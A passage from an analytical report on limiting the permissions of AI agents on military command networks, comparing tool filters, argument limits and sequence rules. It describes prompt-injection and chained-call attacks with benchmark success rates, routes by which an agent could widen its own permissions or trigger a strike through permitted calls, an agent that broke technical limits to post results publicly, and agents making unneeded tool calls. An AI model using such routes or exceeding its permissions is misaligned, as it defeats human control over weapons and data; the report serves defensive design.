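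Supporters of short lists can make the good reply that the tools could be narrower. A unit's programmers could write a tool called "search area" that calls "create task" with the task type fixed, and put only that tool on the list. This would suit an agent with a few routine duties, but it becomes less practical as the permissions draw more distinctions. With the earlier figures of 8 task types, 20 assets and 50 areas, one tool for each type requires 8 tools, one for each type and asset requires 160, and one for each type, asset and area requires 8,000. Long before the list reached 8,000 tools, it would be easier to write permissions that limit arguments.

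Debenedetti and colleagues also note that their filter fails when an agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested this with 60 open-ended tasks that take 7.1 steps on average and require the agent to plan as it goes. The tool filter and other defences that rely on an initial plan made agents much less useful on these tasks. An agent helping a headquarters would often have to plan as it goes too, since a new report may change what it has to do next.

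The filter worked in AgentDojo because the agent chose its tools before it read outside material. A unit could let the agent choose again at each step, but it would do so after reading such material, so a person or a separate program would have to make the later choices. Long sessions create another weakness, which Debenedetti and colleagues identified but did not test. Planted text could tell the agent to wait until a later task gives it the tool the attacker needs. Starting a fresh session for each task would prevent this, but the agent would lose everything it had learned on its watch.

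### Unneeded calls without an attacker

Agents also use authority they do not need when nobody is trying to deceive them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OVERACT* with 720 requests in eight areas of private life, such as banking and health care. Each area had six tools for retrieving information. For every request, they identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy its literal wording, then compared it with the tools that seven models called.

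On average, every model called more tools than it needed. The mean ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, though DeepSeek-v3's figure is low partly because it tended to omit necessary calls. In one example, a user asked for "an update on my finances". The researchers counted only the current-account balance as necessary, but the model also retrieved transactions, savings, cards and account details.

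Many customers would accept a broader answer to that question, and the researchers acknowledge that their standard is strict. To check it against people's preferences, they had human judges assess 340 of the extra calls. The judges considered 71 per cent unwanted, 12 per cent wanted and the rest neutral.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple decision rule. Suppose a model estimates the probability θ that a tool is needed, and that leaving out a needed tool costs r times as much as making an unneeded call. The cheapest policy is to call the tool whenever

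θ > 1 / (1 + r).

If failing to call a useful tool is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the model should call any tool with more than a one-in-ten chance of being useful. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and do not claim to have found the calculation inside any model. It fits their finding that models made almost no extra calls when requests were precise, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as they needed when requests were vague.

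The same account gives some support to short lists, because each extra tool is another that might clear the threshold. When the researchers increased the number of available tools from 4 to 24, unneeded calls rose. They levelled off at 36 and 48, probably because most of the tools added at those sizes were unrelated to the request. A headquarters would therefore gain most by removing tools that resemble the ones its agent needs, such as a second camera or another way to search the same area.

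Short lists helped reliably only when they were exact. The researchers wrote the permitted tools into the models' instructions, and a list of only the necessary tools almost eliminated extra calls without reducing necessary ones. When the researchers added unneeded tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added. A permission check outside the model would not have prevented this, because the extra tools were on the list. Writing an exact list also requires knowing beforehand which tools each request needs, and a unit usually won't know this, as the researchers did.

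OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which an internal agent told to post its results only to an internal channel posted them publicly. The agent also broke through technical limits to do this, so it was not simply misusing a permitted tool.

An unneeded call in OverAct exposes private data, while an unneeded call to a sensor can also leave a road unwatched or reveal a drone's position. An officer who tells an agent to "keep an eye on the northern sector" is making the kind of vague request that produced the most extra calls. If the agent's list of permitted tools includes every sensor in the sector, all of its extra calls to those sensors will pass the check.

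## The case for permissions that limit arguments and effects

An officer who wants an agent to watch the northern sector could prevent many unneeded sensor calls by naming the drones it may use and the areas it may search. People who favour argument limits want this to be the normal way to grant a tool, because a permission that names only the tool leaves the most important choices to the model. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), agents typically have the same access to all their tools, whatever the task requires.

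In an example from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, but text planted in something the agent reads tells it to pay Mallory instead. Both payments use the same tool and the same amount, so a permission can stop the one to Mallory only if it specifies the recipient.

### A permission as a record

A permission of this kind can be written as a record with seven fields: the tool, the action, the objects the agent may act on, the ranges of its other arguments, the number of uses, a time window, and a condition that must hold when the agent makes the call. The table gives three examples with invented values.

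| Field | Searching for boats | Reporting a position | Moving a track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Create task | Send message | Update track |
| Action | Area search | Position report | Change position |
| Permitted objects | Drones 3 and 7; areas A, B and C | The watch officer and the intelligence desk | Tracks 101 to 120 |
| Argument ranges | Optical and infrared sensors both on; 2,000 to 3,000 metres; routine priority | Track number, grid reference and time; no free text | No farther than the object could have travelled since the last update |
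| Number of uses | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Time window | 06:00 to 10:00 | 06:00 to 10:00 | 06:00 to 10:00 |
| Precondition | The drone has no other task | The track is still on the map | A radar report arrived in the last 10 seconds |

In the earlier example, an agent with "create task" could issue 8,000 commands. The search record limits it to one task type, two drones and three areas, which leaves 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 commands. The agent cannot order strikes or payload releases, or use task types published later, because the record lists only area searches and the check refuses everything else.

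The figure of six also depends on the argument ranges. The four sensor modes in the earlier example allow 15 combinations, so a record that did not restrict the modes would permit 6 × 15 = 90 commands, including some that switch on a drone's radar and reveal its position. A fixed priority keeps the agent from delaying other people's searches.

Without a limit on uses, the agent could repeat its six commands all day and keep both drones busy. Li and colleagues' system, ToolFence, reserves one use before it sends a call. It deducts the use if the call succeeds and restores it if it can verify that nothing happened. While the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved. That would suit a network where drones lose their connections, because an agent that could not tell whether its order had arrived could not simply send it again.

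The time window has to cover both the tool call and the action it orders. Otherwise, an agent whose permission ends at 10:00 could order a search at 09:55 that starts at noon. Anduril provides separate scheduling constraints for when Lattice delivers a task and when the asset carries it out.

The check also has to find these values in different parts of the call. In Anduril's "create task", the type of task and its details are in the specification, while the asset that will receive the task is in a separate argument called relations. The objective or a zone to stay inside may arrive as a list of attached records. The task type is fairly easy to read because Anduril gives each type a unique label. Zones need more care, because whoever owns a zone's record can redraw it after the check has approved its identifier. The permission should therefore fix coordinates or name a zone that the agent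 cannot edit.

### Allow, refuse or ask

The permission check compares each call with these records and returns one of three answers. It allows a call c, made at time t in system state s, if

tool(c) = T, action(c) = a, objects(c) ⊆ O, every other argument xᵢ is in its range Rᵢ, n < k, t is in the window W, and the precondition p(s) is true,

where n is the number of uses so far and k is the limit. If any part fails, the default answer is to refuse. A unit can also write wider records for calls that the software should hold for a person.

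Suppose the officer would consider sending drones 3 and 7 to other areas but wants to decide each time. One task type, two drones and all 50 areas on the map make 100 possible commands. The check would allow 6 of these, send the other 94 to the officer for a decision, and refuse the remaining 7,900 of the original 8,000.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a working system with these three answers. Its rules can test a tool's name, its arguments and the state of the system. The software first refuses any call on a fixed list of dangerous actions. Next, if the agent is in read-only mode, it refuses any call that would make a change. It then applies bans specific to the current job, followed by the rules of the host application and those of the current mode. If no rule matches, it asks for confirmation when the tool is flagged as requiring it, and otherwise allows the call.

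That last step makes Agentao unsuitable as a model for a weapons network, even though Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, because a call goes through if somebody forgets to write a rule and the tool has no flag. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the safer order. It applies rules that forbid calls, then rules that allow them, and blocks all other calls.

When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns an error message that explains the refusal and suggests that the agent try other tools or arguments. This helps an office agent finish its work, but on a command network it might also encourage an agent to look for a permitted way to do what was just blocked. Progent can instead stop the agent or notify the user, and either seems appropriate when the blocked call would move or fire a weapon.

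Permissions may need to change during a task, which gives an attacker another target. Progent uses a language model to propose changes and a separate program, called a solver, to compare the old and new rules. If C(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, a change to P′ only narrows the agent's permissions when

C(P′) ⊆ C(P).

The software applies such a change automatically and sends any other change for approval. In the search example, dropping area C would reduce the six commands to four and take effect at once. Replacing area C with area D would still leave six commands, but somebody would have to approve the two new ones.

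This stops planted text from widening the agent's permissions unnoticed, as long as the approver is careful. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the simulated office that Debenedetti and colleagues built, only 6 per cent of changes needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees also depend on correct and complete rules, which people can easily get wrong.

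### Many narrow tools or one broad tool

A unit can limit an agent to the same six commands in two ways. Its programmers could write a tool called "search coast" that fixes the task type, sensors and priority in code and lets the agent choose only one of two drones and one of three areas. Or they could let the agent keep "create task" and put rules on that tool's arguments.

The narrow tool doesn't show the model an option to strike, and in Uppala's experiment hiding an option worked better than forbidding it. An auditor can also understand the tool from its name and two short lists. But somebody has to write, test and maintain code for each tool, and Zhang and colleagues found that an agent with many similar tools tends to make more unneeded calls. The narrow tool also needs credentials to call "create task" itself. If those credentials cover all 8,000 commands, a bug in the tool could expose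 those commands, and the tool could become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

Rules on a broad tool are easier to change. An officer could add area D by editing one field, and a single check could count uses and look up the time and the weapons control order for every tool on the network. But the check has to interpret arguments exactly as Lattice does. If a place can be given as either coordinates or the identifier of a record, a rule that handles only coordinates must refuse identifiers, or an agent could use one to reach a forbidden place. Rules for a broad tool also tend to accumulate exceptions, as Hardy's rule for opening files did.

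The two methods work well together. Jin and colleagues separate which tools a model can see from which calls the software will authorise. A unit could show the agent a few narrow tools and still check every resulting "create task" call just before it reaches Lattice. A wrong command would then get through only if a mistake in the narrow tool's code coincided with a mistake in the rules.

### Messages and tracks

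"Send message" is harder to narrow than "create task" because free text has no range to limit. The record in the table limits the agent to two recipients and one format, a position report. NATO already has a standard for text messages, ADatP-3, which sets rules and vocabulary for formats that both people and computers can use. A check can test each field of such a message, including whether the grid reference is well formed, the track exists and the time is recent. If the format has a line for remarks, the check should require it to be empty, since it could carry instructions to another model.

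A message in a standard format can still do harm. Drone control stations built to NATO's standard use messages from the same system to exchange data with headquarters, so whoever writes the permission record still has to find out what each recipient's software does with each format. The limits can also block useful messages. An agent confined to position reports cannot report that the bridge it was watching has collapsed. The agent should ask before sending a message like that, so that a person reads the free text first.

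The record for "update track" allows changes to a track's position but not to its classification or expiry time. The limit on classification prevents both dangerous edits in the earlier table of weapons control orders.

A false position can still do harm, for instance by misdirecting a drone that is following the track. The range in the table therefore limits each move to d ≤ v × Δt, where v is the object's greatest plausible speed and Δt is the time since the last update. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so the check would refuse a jump of 40 kilometres. But it would accept sixteen false moves of 2.5 kilometres in the same direction, because a record that covers one call at a time cannot limit their total.

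### Naming effects, and NATO's levels of control

Argument limits protect only against the arguments their writer anticipated. A rule on effects lists what may happen, whichever tool or argument causes it. ToolFence takes each tool's effect label, such as reading, communication, payment or deletion, from a reviewed list, so the model cannot get a payment through by describing it as reading.

A military unit might label actions by effect, such as observing, emitting, moving and releasing a weapon. A single rule against agents causing emissions would then cover a drone's radar, a ship's radar and a radio relay. The labels would have to apply to task types and sensor modes, since "create task" can produce all four effects. They would also be unreliable wherever the effect depends on the state of the system, as it does when an agent relabels a track.

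Armed forces already grade control over drones in roughly this way. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that lets one member's control station work with another's drones, has five levels of interoperability. FAS's *Interoperability Levels*, a slide on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, lists them:

| Level | What the other unit can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data indirectly |
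| 2 | Receive data directly from the drone's payload |
| 3 | Level 2, and control the payload |
| 4 | Level 3, and control the aircraft |
| 5 | Level 4, and launch and recover it |

NATO explains that levels 3 to 5 assume that a unit other than the drone's own may operate the drone or its payload. An agent that borrows a drone for a task would be in a similar position. At level 3, it could point the camera while a person flew the aircraft. The standard also adjusts particular equipment requirements to each level, according to GlobalSpec's description of a NATO implementation guide. The U.S. Army has built messages based on the standard into its own specifications and expanded the process for handing over control.

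The precedent supports dividing control by effect, but it lacks much of what a permission record needs. The standard covers what connected systems can do, and NATO states that it does not set out concepts of operations for using them. Its levels do not limit areas, hours or numbers of uses. They also have no separate step for weapons, although the third edition includes messages for weapons as well as for cameras and radar. A permission for "level 3" would therefore also have to name the payload.

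### What argument checks stopped in tests

Li and colleagues measured how often argument limits matter by comparing the tool calls required by the user's task with those required by the attack in each of AgentDojo's 629 test cases. In 524 cases, the attack needed at least one tool that the task did not. In 85, it used only the task's tools but changed a sensitive argument, such as a recipient, file path or account. The other 20 had no comparable tool call, mostly because the attacker only wanted the agent to stop working. The last two groups make up 16.7 per cent of the cases, which probably accounts for the 17 per cent that Debenedetti and colleagues said a tool filter could not stop.

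The 85 cases include 42 of the 144 banking cases, or 29 per cent, but only 18 of the 240 office workspace cases, or 7.5 per cent. A headquarters is probably more like the bank, since its agent would rely mainly on a few powerful tools and the danger comes from the names and numbers the agent supplies.

To limit arguments, ToolFence has a separate language model turn the user's request into permission records before the agent reads any outside material. Ordinary software then checks every call against the records. If the agent needs a step that no record covers, another language model decides whether to add a record. ToolFence and some other systems also trace whether a value came from the user or from something the agent read. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this kind of tracing.

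The table shows results on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged over six styles of attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| Tool filter | 1.5% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% |
| ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% |

ToolFence reduced the agent's usefulness by 2.0 percentage points, and the tool filter reduced it by 18. The finer permissions did less harm to usefulness because they could leave a tool available while limiting what the agent did with it. Shi and colleagues give the same reason for the filter's poor results in their own tests, where it either removed a tool the task needed or allowed any use of it.

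CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others published in 2025, uses one model to plan from the user's request and another to process untrusted material. A special interpreter runs the plan and tracks the data. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but it was much slower. On 200 test cases, the agent averaged 6.31 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence (1.63 times as long) and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL (12.95 times). Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves and used the same model for both roles, so its developers might have obtained better figures.

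An experiment that removed parts of ToolFence gives more direct evidence for argument limits. It tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks through tool results and stored memory. The attacks succeeded 45.4 per cent of the time without a defence, 24.0 per cent with ToolFence minus its argument checks, and 5.1 per cent with the complete system. The argument checks changed the agent's task completion rate under attack by less than a percentage point.

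Li and colleagues also tested the separate fields of a permission on 285 calls that the check should refuse. Limiting the tool stopped 31 of them, and limiting where argument values could come from stopped 23 more. Requiring the right stage of the task stopped another 113, limiting the number of uses stopped a further 113, and 5 got through. The researchers added the wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test themselves, so the two counts of 113 are little evidence of how agents misbehave in practice. But a permission that limited only the tool and the sources of argument values would have let those calls through.

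*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of least privilege should measure wrong refusals as well as blocked attacks. In the same experiment, ToolFence accepted all 227 legitimate calls. But when the researchers removed the model that could add missing records, the agent completed 35.8 per cent of its tasks under attack, compared with 44.3 per cent for the full system and 40.1 per cent with no defence. With its records fixed in advance, ToolFence refused steps that the tasks required. A military unit would probably want a person to add missing records, so this approach would also require staff time to keep them up to date.

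Progent's results also support permissions of this kind. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues obtained these figures with an approver that accepted every proposed widening of the permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each widening, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Most of the attacks that still worked on Agent Security Bench used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate ones, and the researchers' handwritten rules stopped these as well.

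Both teams tested their own systems, mostly on attacks not designed to defeat them. ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a set of attacks that spread their instructions over several emails, calendar entries and search results, so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job. With Qwen3-max, 76.3 per cent of these attacks succeeded without a defence and 29.4 per cent with ToolFence. Li and colleagues partly blame the step that adds missing records, where the reviewing model could approve overly broad permissions. The attackers had refined these attacks against a different model, so an intelligence service that could practise against the actual system might do better.

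### When a permitted argument is wrong

The main objection to argument limits is that a call can satisfy every field of its record and still be a mistake. Suppose the search record also allowed one payload release in area B before 10:00. The check could confirm that the coordinates were inside area B, but the officer who approved the area at 06:00 could not know what would be there at 09:30. If a fishing boat had replaced the intended target, the release would still pass the check.

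A precondition can reduce this danger, for example by blocking any release while the shared map shows a friendly or unidentified object within 500 metres of the aim point. The map contains only what sensors have detected and people or programs have labelled, so an undetected boat would not block the release. An agent that could also edit tracks might move a detected boat's record away from the aim point, which is a strong reason not to give both permissions to the same agent.

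Sometimes the mistake is in the permission itself. All five calls that got past ToolFence in the test of its fields came from one banking task, in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The software restricted the payment to the recipient the user had named, as it should. Li and colleagues regard this as an intrinsic limit of their method. Similarly, an officer who copied a false grid reference from a deceptive radio report into an agent's orders would create a precise permission for the wrong place.

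An attacker can also influence which permitted commands an agent chooses. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot stop such attacks, and give the example of text that persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid ones. A planted report could similarly persuade the search agent to use only the six permitted calls but send both drones to area A while enemy boats passed through area C.

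Supporters of argument limits can accept all of this and reply that the limits are meant to make the worst permitted outcome tolerable. The six search commands can probably do no worse than leave two areas unwatched for a morning, a small loss compared with the strikes among the original 8,000. The reply is convincing for searches, position reports and most other work that a commander could tolerate being done badly, but much weaker for weapons. A record that allows one release, in one area, within one hour still allows the agent to hit the wrong thing there. To rule that out with a narrower permission, the officer would already have to know exactly what was at the aim point at the moment of release, and by then would have made most of the decision that the agent was supposed to help with.

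## The case for rules over whole sequences of actions

A permission that limits each move of a track to 2.5 kilometres still lets an agent move the track 40 kilometres in sixteen steps. People who favour sequence rules think such cases are common. They want the permission check to cover the combined result of a series of calls as well as each call on its own.

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of authority in autonomous systems, makes the military version of this argument in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. When an agent makes hundreds of small decisions a minute, Oktenli writes, "judging actions one at a time is judging the wrong thing". Each step, such as moving, scanning or opening something, can look permissible while the sequence causes harm, and a check that examines steps in isolation will miss that harm.

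Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-linked group had persuaded a model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks that combine harmless-looking tool calls, points out that the attackers had split their goal into small, innocent-looking tasks.

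Oktenli proposes three remedies. A mechanism outside the model should enforce permission to act, the system should pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive, and the conditions should be stricter for more sensitive targets. The article reports no tests. All three remedies judge an action when the agent proposes it, so they would stop a sequence that ended in the agent's own strike but would probably miss one that ended in a camera request and led another unit to fire. To catch the second sequence, the check needs a record of what has already happened and a way to work out what could happen next.

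### Asking what an agent can reach

Computer scientists call this a reachability problem. The state s of a system is everything about it that matters to the rules, such as the label on each track, the weapons control order in force and the messages that have arrived. A call moves the system from one state to another. Let Reach(s₀, P) be the set containing the present state s₀ and every state that some series of calls permitted by the rules P can produce. If F is the set of forbidden states, the rules are safe when

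Reach(s₀, P) ∩ F = ∅.

A tool's authority A(s) covers the effects of one call. Reach covers the effects of any number of calls to any of the agent's tools, in any order, so it can include harm that no tool could cause with a single call at the start.

A person cannot check this by reading through the possible sequences. Even ignoring arguments, six tools give 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 + 7,776 = 9,330 sequences of one to five calls. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need almost four 40-hour weeks. There are about 73 million sequences of up to ten calls. Arguments add far more, since an agent that may issue 8,000 different "create task" commands can issue 64 million ordered pairs of them.

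But many sequences end in the same state, so software can search the states instead of the sequences. It starts from s₀, tries every permitted call, records each new state, and repeats this from those states until it finds no new ones. It needs to examine each state only once, no matter how many sequences lead there.

This search is certain to finish only if the number of states is finite. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), modeled a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and rights in the cells. A command can test whether certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. They proved that no procedure can determine, for every such system, whether any series of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

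The proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, so that the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no general procedure can predict this for every such machine, so no procedure can always detect leaks.

The question may still be answerable for a particular system. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also identified restrictions that make it answerable, including a ban on creating new rows and columns, which fixes the table's size. With 3 programs, 4 objects and 2 kinds of right, the table has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 yes-or-no entries and at most 2²⁴ states, or about 16.8 million. A computer can search that many, although searching larger tables can take impossibly long.

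New tracks, tasks and messages appear on a military network all day, so its full state has no fixed size. A unit can still model a small part of the network, such as one track, one air defence battery and the orders in force. A search for routes to a forbidden state then covers only the model, so the model should treat every doubtful step as possible. If the search still finds no route, the real system should have none either. But the unit will have to deal with false alarms about routes that the real system would block.

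### An engagement in three permitted calls

Suppose an agent at a headquarters has one tool for tasking a sensor, one for updating tracks and one for sending messages to an air defence battery. The battery is under weapons tight, and one of the tracks is an unidentified aircraft. In this simplified model, the crew fires when three conditions hold: the aircraft's position is recent enough to aim at, its track is labelled hostile, and headquarters has asked the crew to watch it. Each tool can bring about one of these conditions. The table shows the state diagram, with a row for each state before the crew fires.

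| Present state | After "task sensor" | After "update track" | After "send message" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fresh | Hostile | Watched |
| Fresh | No change | Fresh and hostile | Fresh and watched |
| Hostile | Fresh and hostile | No change | Hostile and watched |
| Watched | Fresh and watched | Hostile and watched | No change |
| Fresh and hostile | No change | No change | Crew fires |
| Fresh and watched | No change | Crew fires | No change |
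| Hostile and watched | Crew fires | No change | No change |

The agent can make the three calls in six sequences, and all six end with the crew firing. The crew would believe it was following its orders, yet nobody would have identified the aircraft or authorised the agent to bring about an attack. In two of the six sequences, the last call is a request to point a sensor. No list of dangerous calls would include that request, and refusing it everywhere would make the agent useless for surveillance.

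A real crew would want more evidence than a label, but an agent might be able to alter some of that evidence too. Anduril's *Entity*, which describes Lattice's data model as of mid-2025, marks the recorded result of a military identification query as a field that users can override. If a crew checked the label against the query reply on its screen, the same agent might have edited both. A battery that sent its own query would get independent evidence.

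The model also has to include changes that other people and machines make. Suppose the permission check refused only the last call in each sequence. The agent could label the aircraft hostile and ask the crew to watch it before the check refused its request to task the sensor. If a radar swept the area a few seconds later, the position would become fresh anyway and the crew would fire. The model therefore has to treat "hostile and watched" as a forbidden state too. The same reasoning applies when a commander changes the order from weapons hold to weapons tight while an agent's false label is on the map.

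Adding the three weapons control orders to the model gives 8 × 3 = 24 states, which is still tiny. Adding tracks increases the number much faster, and twenty tracks with eight states each have 8²⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. If the tracks do not affect one another, software can search them separately and examine only 160 states. But tracks are connected when, for example, a camera has to turn away from one aircraft to look at another, so whoever builds the model has to decide which connections matter.

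### Separating duties

Separation of duty is a rule that no one may carry out every step of a sensitive procedure alone. Businesses apply it by having one employee order goods and another approve the payment. For the battery, the rule could let an agent change a track's label or message the crew about that track, but not both. The agent would keep all three tools and could still use each on different tracks.

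With this rule, the agent cannot reach "hostile and watched" or "crew fires". If it has looked at the aircraft and labelled it hostile, the check blocks the message. If it has looked at the aircraft and alerted the crew, the check blocks the label.

The rule needs both halves. An officer who considered only the obvious order, in which the agent looks, relabels and then reports, might forbid only messages after a label change. That would block three of the six orders and leave open the three in which the message comes before the label change. A search of the eight states would find those three immediately, which is a good reason to run one even on rules that seem complete.

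The rule also blocks a sequence of actions that the unit wants. If the aircraft really is attacking, the agent should point a camera at it, label it hostile and warn the crew. The check would refuse the warning, so somebody else would have to send it, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 10 kilometres in 40 seconds. The rule would also stop an agent from telling the crew that it had matched an unknown aircraft to a friendly flight plan and relabelled it.

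A unit could soften the rule by applying it only to hostile labels, which would allow the message about the friendly aircraft. Under weapons free, however, removing a friendly label is enough to expose an aircraft to fire, so the rule would have to cover that edit too. The unit could instead permit a fixed-format warning stating that a machine had applied the label and no person had confirmed it. The crew would then have to make the second judgement itself, possibly with very little time.

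A simpler version gives the label tool and the message tool to different agents. An auditor could verify this by reading the two agents' short tool lists. But the first agent could never message a crew, and the second could never correct a label, even on tracks where it would be harmless for one agent to do both.

### Permissions that edit permissions

In the battery example, the rules stay the same while the agent acts. But some calls change the rules, and a search that treats P as fixed will then miss some reachable states, so the rules have to be part of the state. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had this problem in mind, since the commands in their model exist to change who holds which rights.

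Lattice's task catalogues, which list the tasks each asset accepts, are a possible example. Anduril's 2025 data model marks the whole catalogue as overridable, which agrees with the company's guide from the same period. If a fielded system allowed such overrides, an agent with both "override entity" and "create task" could add a task type to a drone's catalogue and then order the drone to perform it.

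In the earlier example, catalogues cut the 8,000 commands to 3,000. Each edit that added one task type to one asset would allow 50 more commands, one for each area on the map. Adding the five missing task types to each of the 20 assets would take a hundred edits and allow the remaining 5,000 commands.

It is unclear whether the current version of Lattice still permits this. Neither Anduril's current overview of tasks nor *Listen as agent*, its reference for receiving them, mentions overriding a catalogue, but the omission does not show that the company has removed the marking. A unit that intends to rely on catalogues as a limit should first try to override one on a test system.

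Map zones could raise the same problem less visibly. Anduril's data model includes an "engagement zone", which allows an object to be engaged if it enters another object's zone. If a weapon's rules refer to these zones, an agent allowed to publish areas on the map could in effect grant permission to fire, even though its tool would appear on the allow-list as one for drawing shapes. The documentation does not specify whose zones count or which systems act on them.

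The Five Eyes agencies' advice to stop agents changing their own privileges would not cover either case, because the catalogue is part of a drone and the zone is part of the map, so neither is one of the agent's own privileges. A safer rule would bar an agent from changing any record that a permission check or a weapon uses to decide what to allow. On a network such as Lattice, someone would have to find all of these records, including many ordinary-looking fields.

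Reachability also supports Progent's practice of automatically accepting changes that only narrow an agent's permissions, because an agent that can make fewer calls cannot reach any new states. However, removing a protective call, such as one that cancels a task, can leave the agent stuck in a bad state, even though it makes no new states reachable.

### How often agents complete a harmful sequence

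*STAC* tested whether language models detect sequences of harmless-looking tool calls that together cause harm. Li and colleagues, who are not the ToolFence team, used a language model to plan chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call revealed the harmful purpose. Their system then ran each chain in a simulated environment to confirm that it worked. In one example, a user asks an agent to compress a document, delete the original as a duplicate and then clear out old archives. The last step destroys the only remaining copy.

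The 483 cases covered banking, travel, office work, spam filtering and 62 simpler settings. After up to three attempts by the attacking model, the eight models tested completed the last step in 91.2 per cent of cases on average. Seven of the eight exceeded 90 per cent. Explicit refusals stayed below 4 per cent throughout.

These numbers are evidence against trusting a model to notice a bad sequence, but the test's design limits what they show about sequence rules. The models were asked to take only the last step, after receiving a prepared history in which an agent appeared to have taken the earlier ones. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker with direct access could forge such a history. That is plausible, but a command network could keep its own record of past calls where no user could edit it.

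Across 390 cases, the last request succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time by itself and 95.1 per cent when the harmless steps came first. Most of the successes therefore came from models making a harmful call when asked. An argument limit, such as a ban on deleting files in bulk, could probably stop some of those calls without a record of what the agent did before.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on real file and browser tools, where the attacker could see descriptions of the tools but not the data behind them. Prepared chains succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts, and improvised ones in 12.5 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 32 matched tasks, but an outsider clearly did much worse than somebody who knew the system. The lower success rates for outsiders therefore offer little reassurance about an insider at a headquarters.

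The researchers tested five defences, all of them text added to the agent's instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4.1.

| Defence | After one attempt | After three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text with a special character | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| List ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise what the user has asked for overall | 79.3% | 87.0% |
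| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Follow guidelines learned from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits helped most at first, but much of the gain was gone by the third attempt. The gain from learning from earlier attacks faded less, but the agent still did what the attacker wanted in more than three-quarters of cases.

When the researchers gave the attacking model the exact text of the defence, its success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. It generated arguments for getting around the defence instead of relying on a natural build-up, which gave the agent something to refuse. This supports the view that the danger comes more from the accumulated context than from clever wording.

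Two of the defences ask the model to consider the whole conversation. Li and colleagues treat them as rough stand-ins for monitoring whole sequences and conclude that reasoning over a sequence is insufficient by itself. That conclusion holds for a model asked to reflect on its own history. *STAC* makes a strong case that models miss harmful sequences, but it does not measure the remedy that supporters of sequence rules propose, which is software that stores the state and refuses forbidden transitions, as in the battery example. The researchers list monitors based on audit logs, patterns of action and changes of state as future work.

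*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 644 cases in 28 environments. One of its five kinds of attack adapts the method from *STAC* and lets the attacking model revise its requests as it goes. The table compares that attack with two others. In one, a user tries to persuade the agent to carry out the whole harmful task, and in the other, somebody plants text that the agent stores in its long-term memory.

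| Model | Persuasion | Chain of harmless-looking calls | Planted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.2% | 73.3% | 38.8% |

Chains worked better than persuasion on every model, and the gap was widest for models that resisted persuasion well. Part of the gap may come from the test's design, which gave the attacker up to 20 turns for a chain and only 7 for persuasion. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the models that were better at resisting openly harmful requests did not resist chains equally well.

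Spreading an attack out also helped outsiders who could only plant text in material the agent read. GPT-5.1 carried out the attacker's task in 2.1 per cent of cases after a single planted message and in 21.5 per cent when the planted text was spread over several turns. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted both versions every time. An agent at a headquarters would read many reports from the same sources over a watch, giving a patient adversary several turns in which to plant text.

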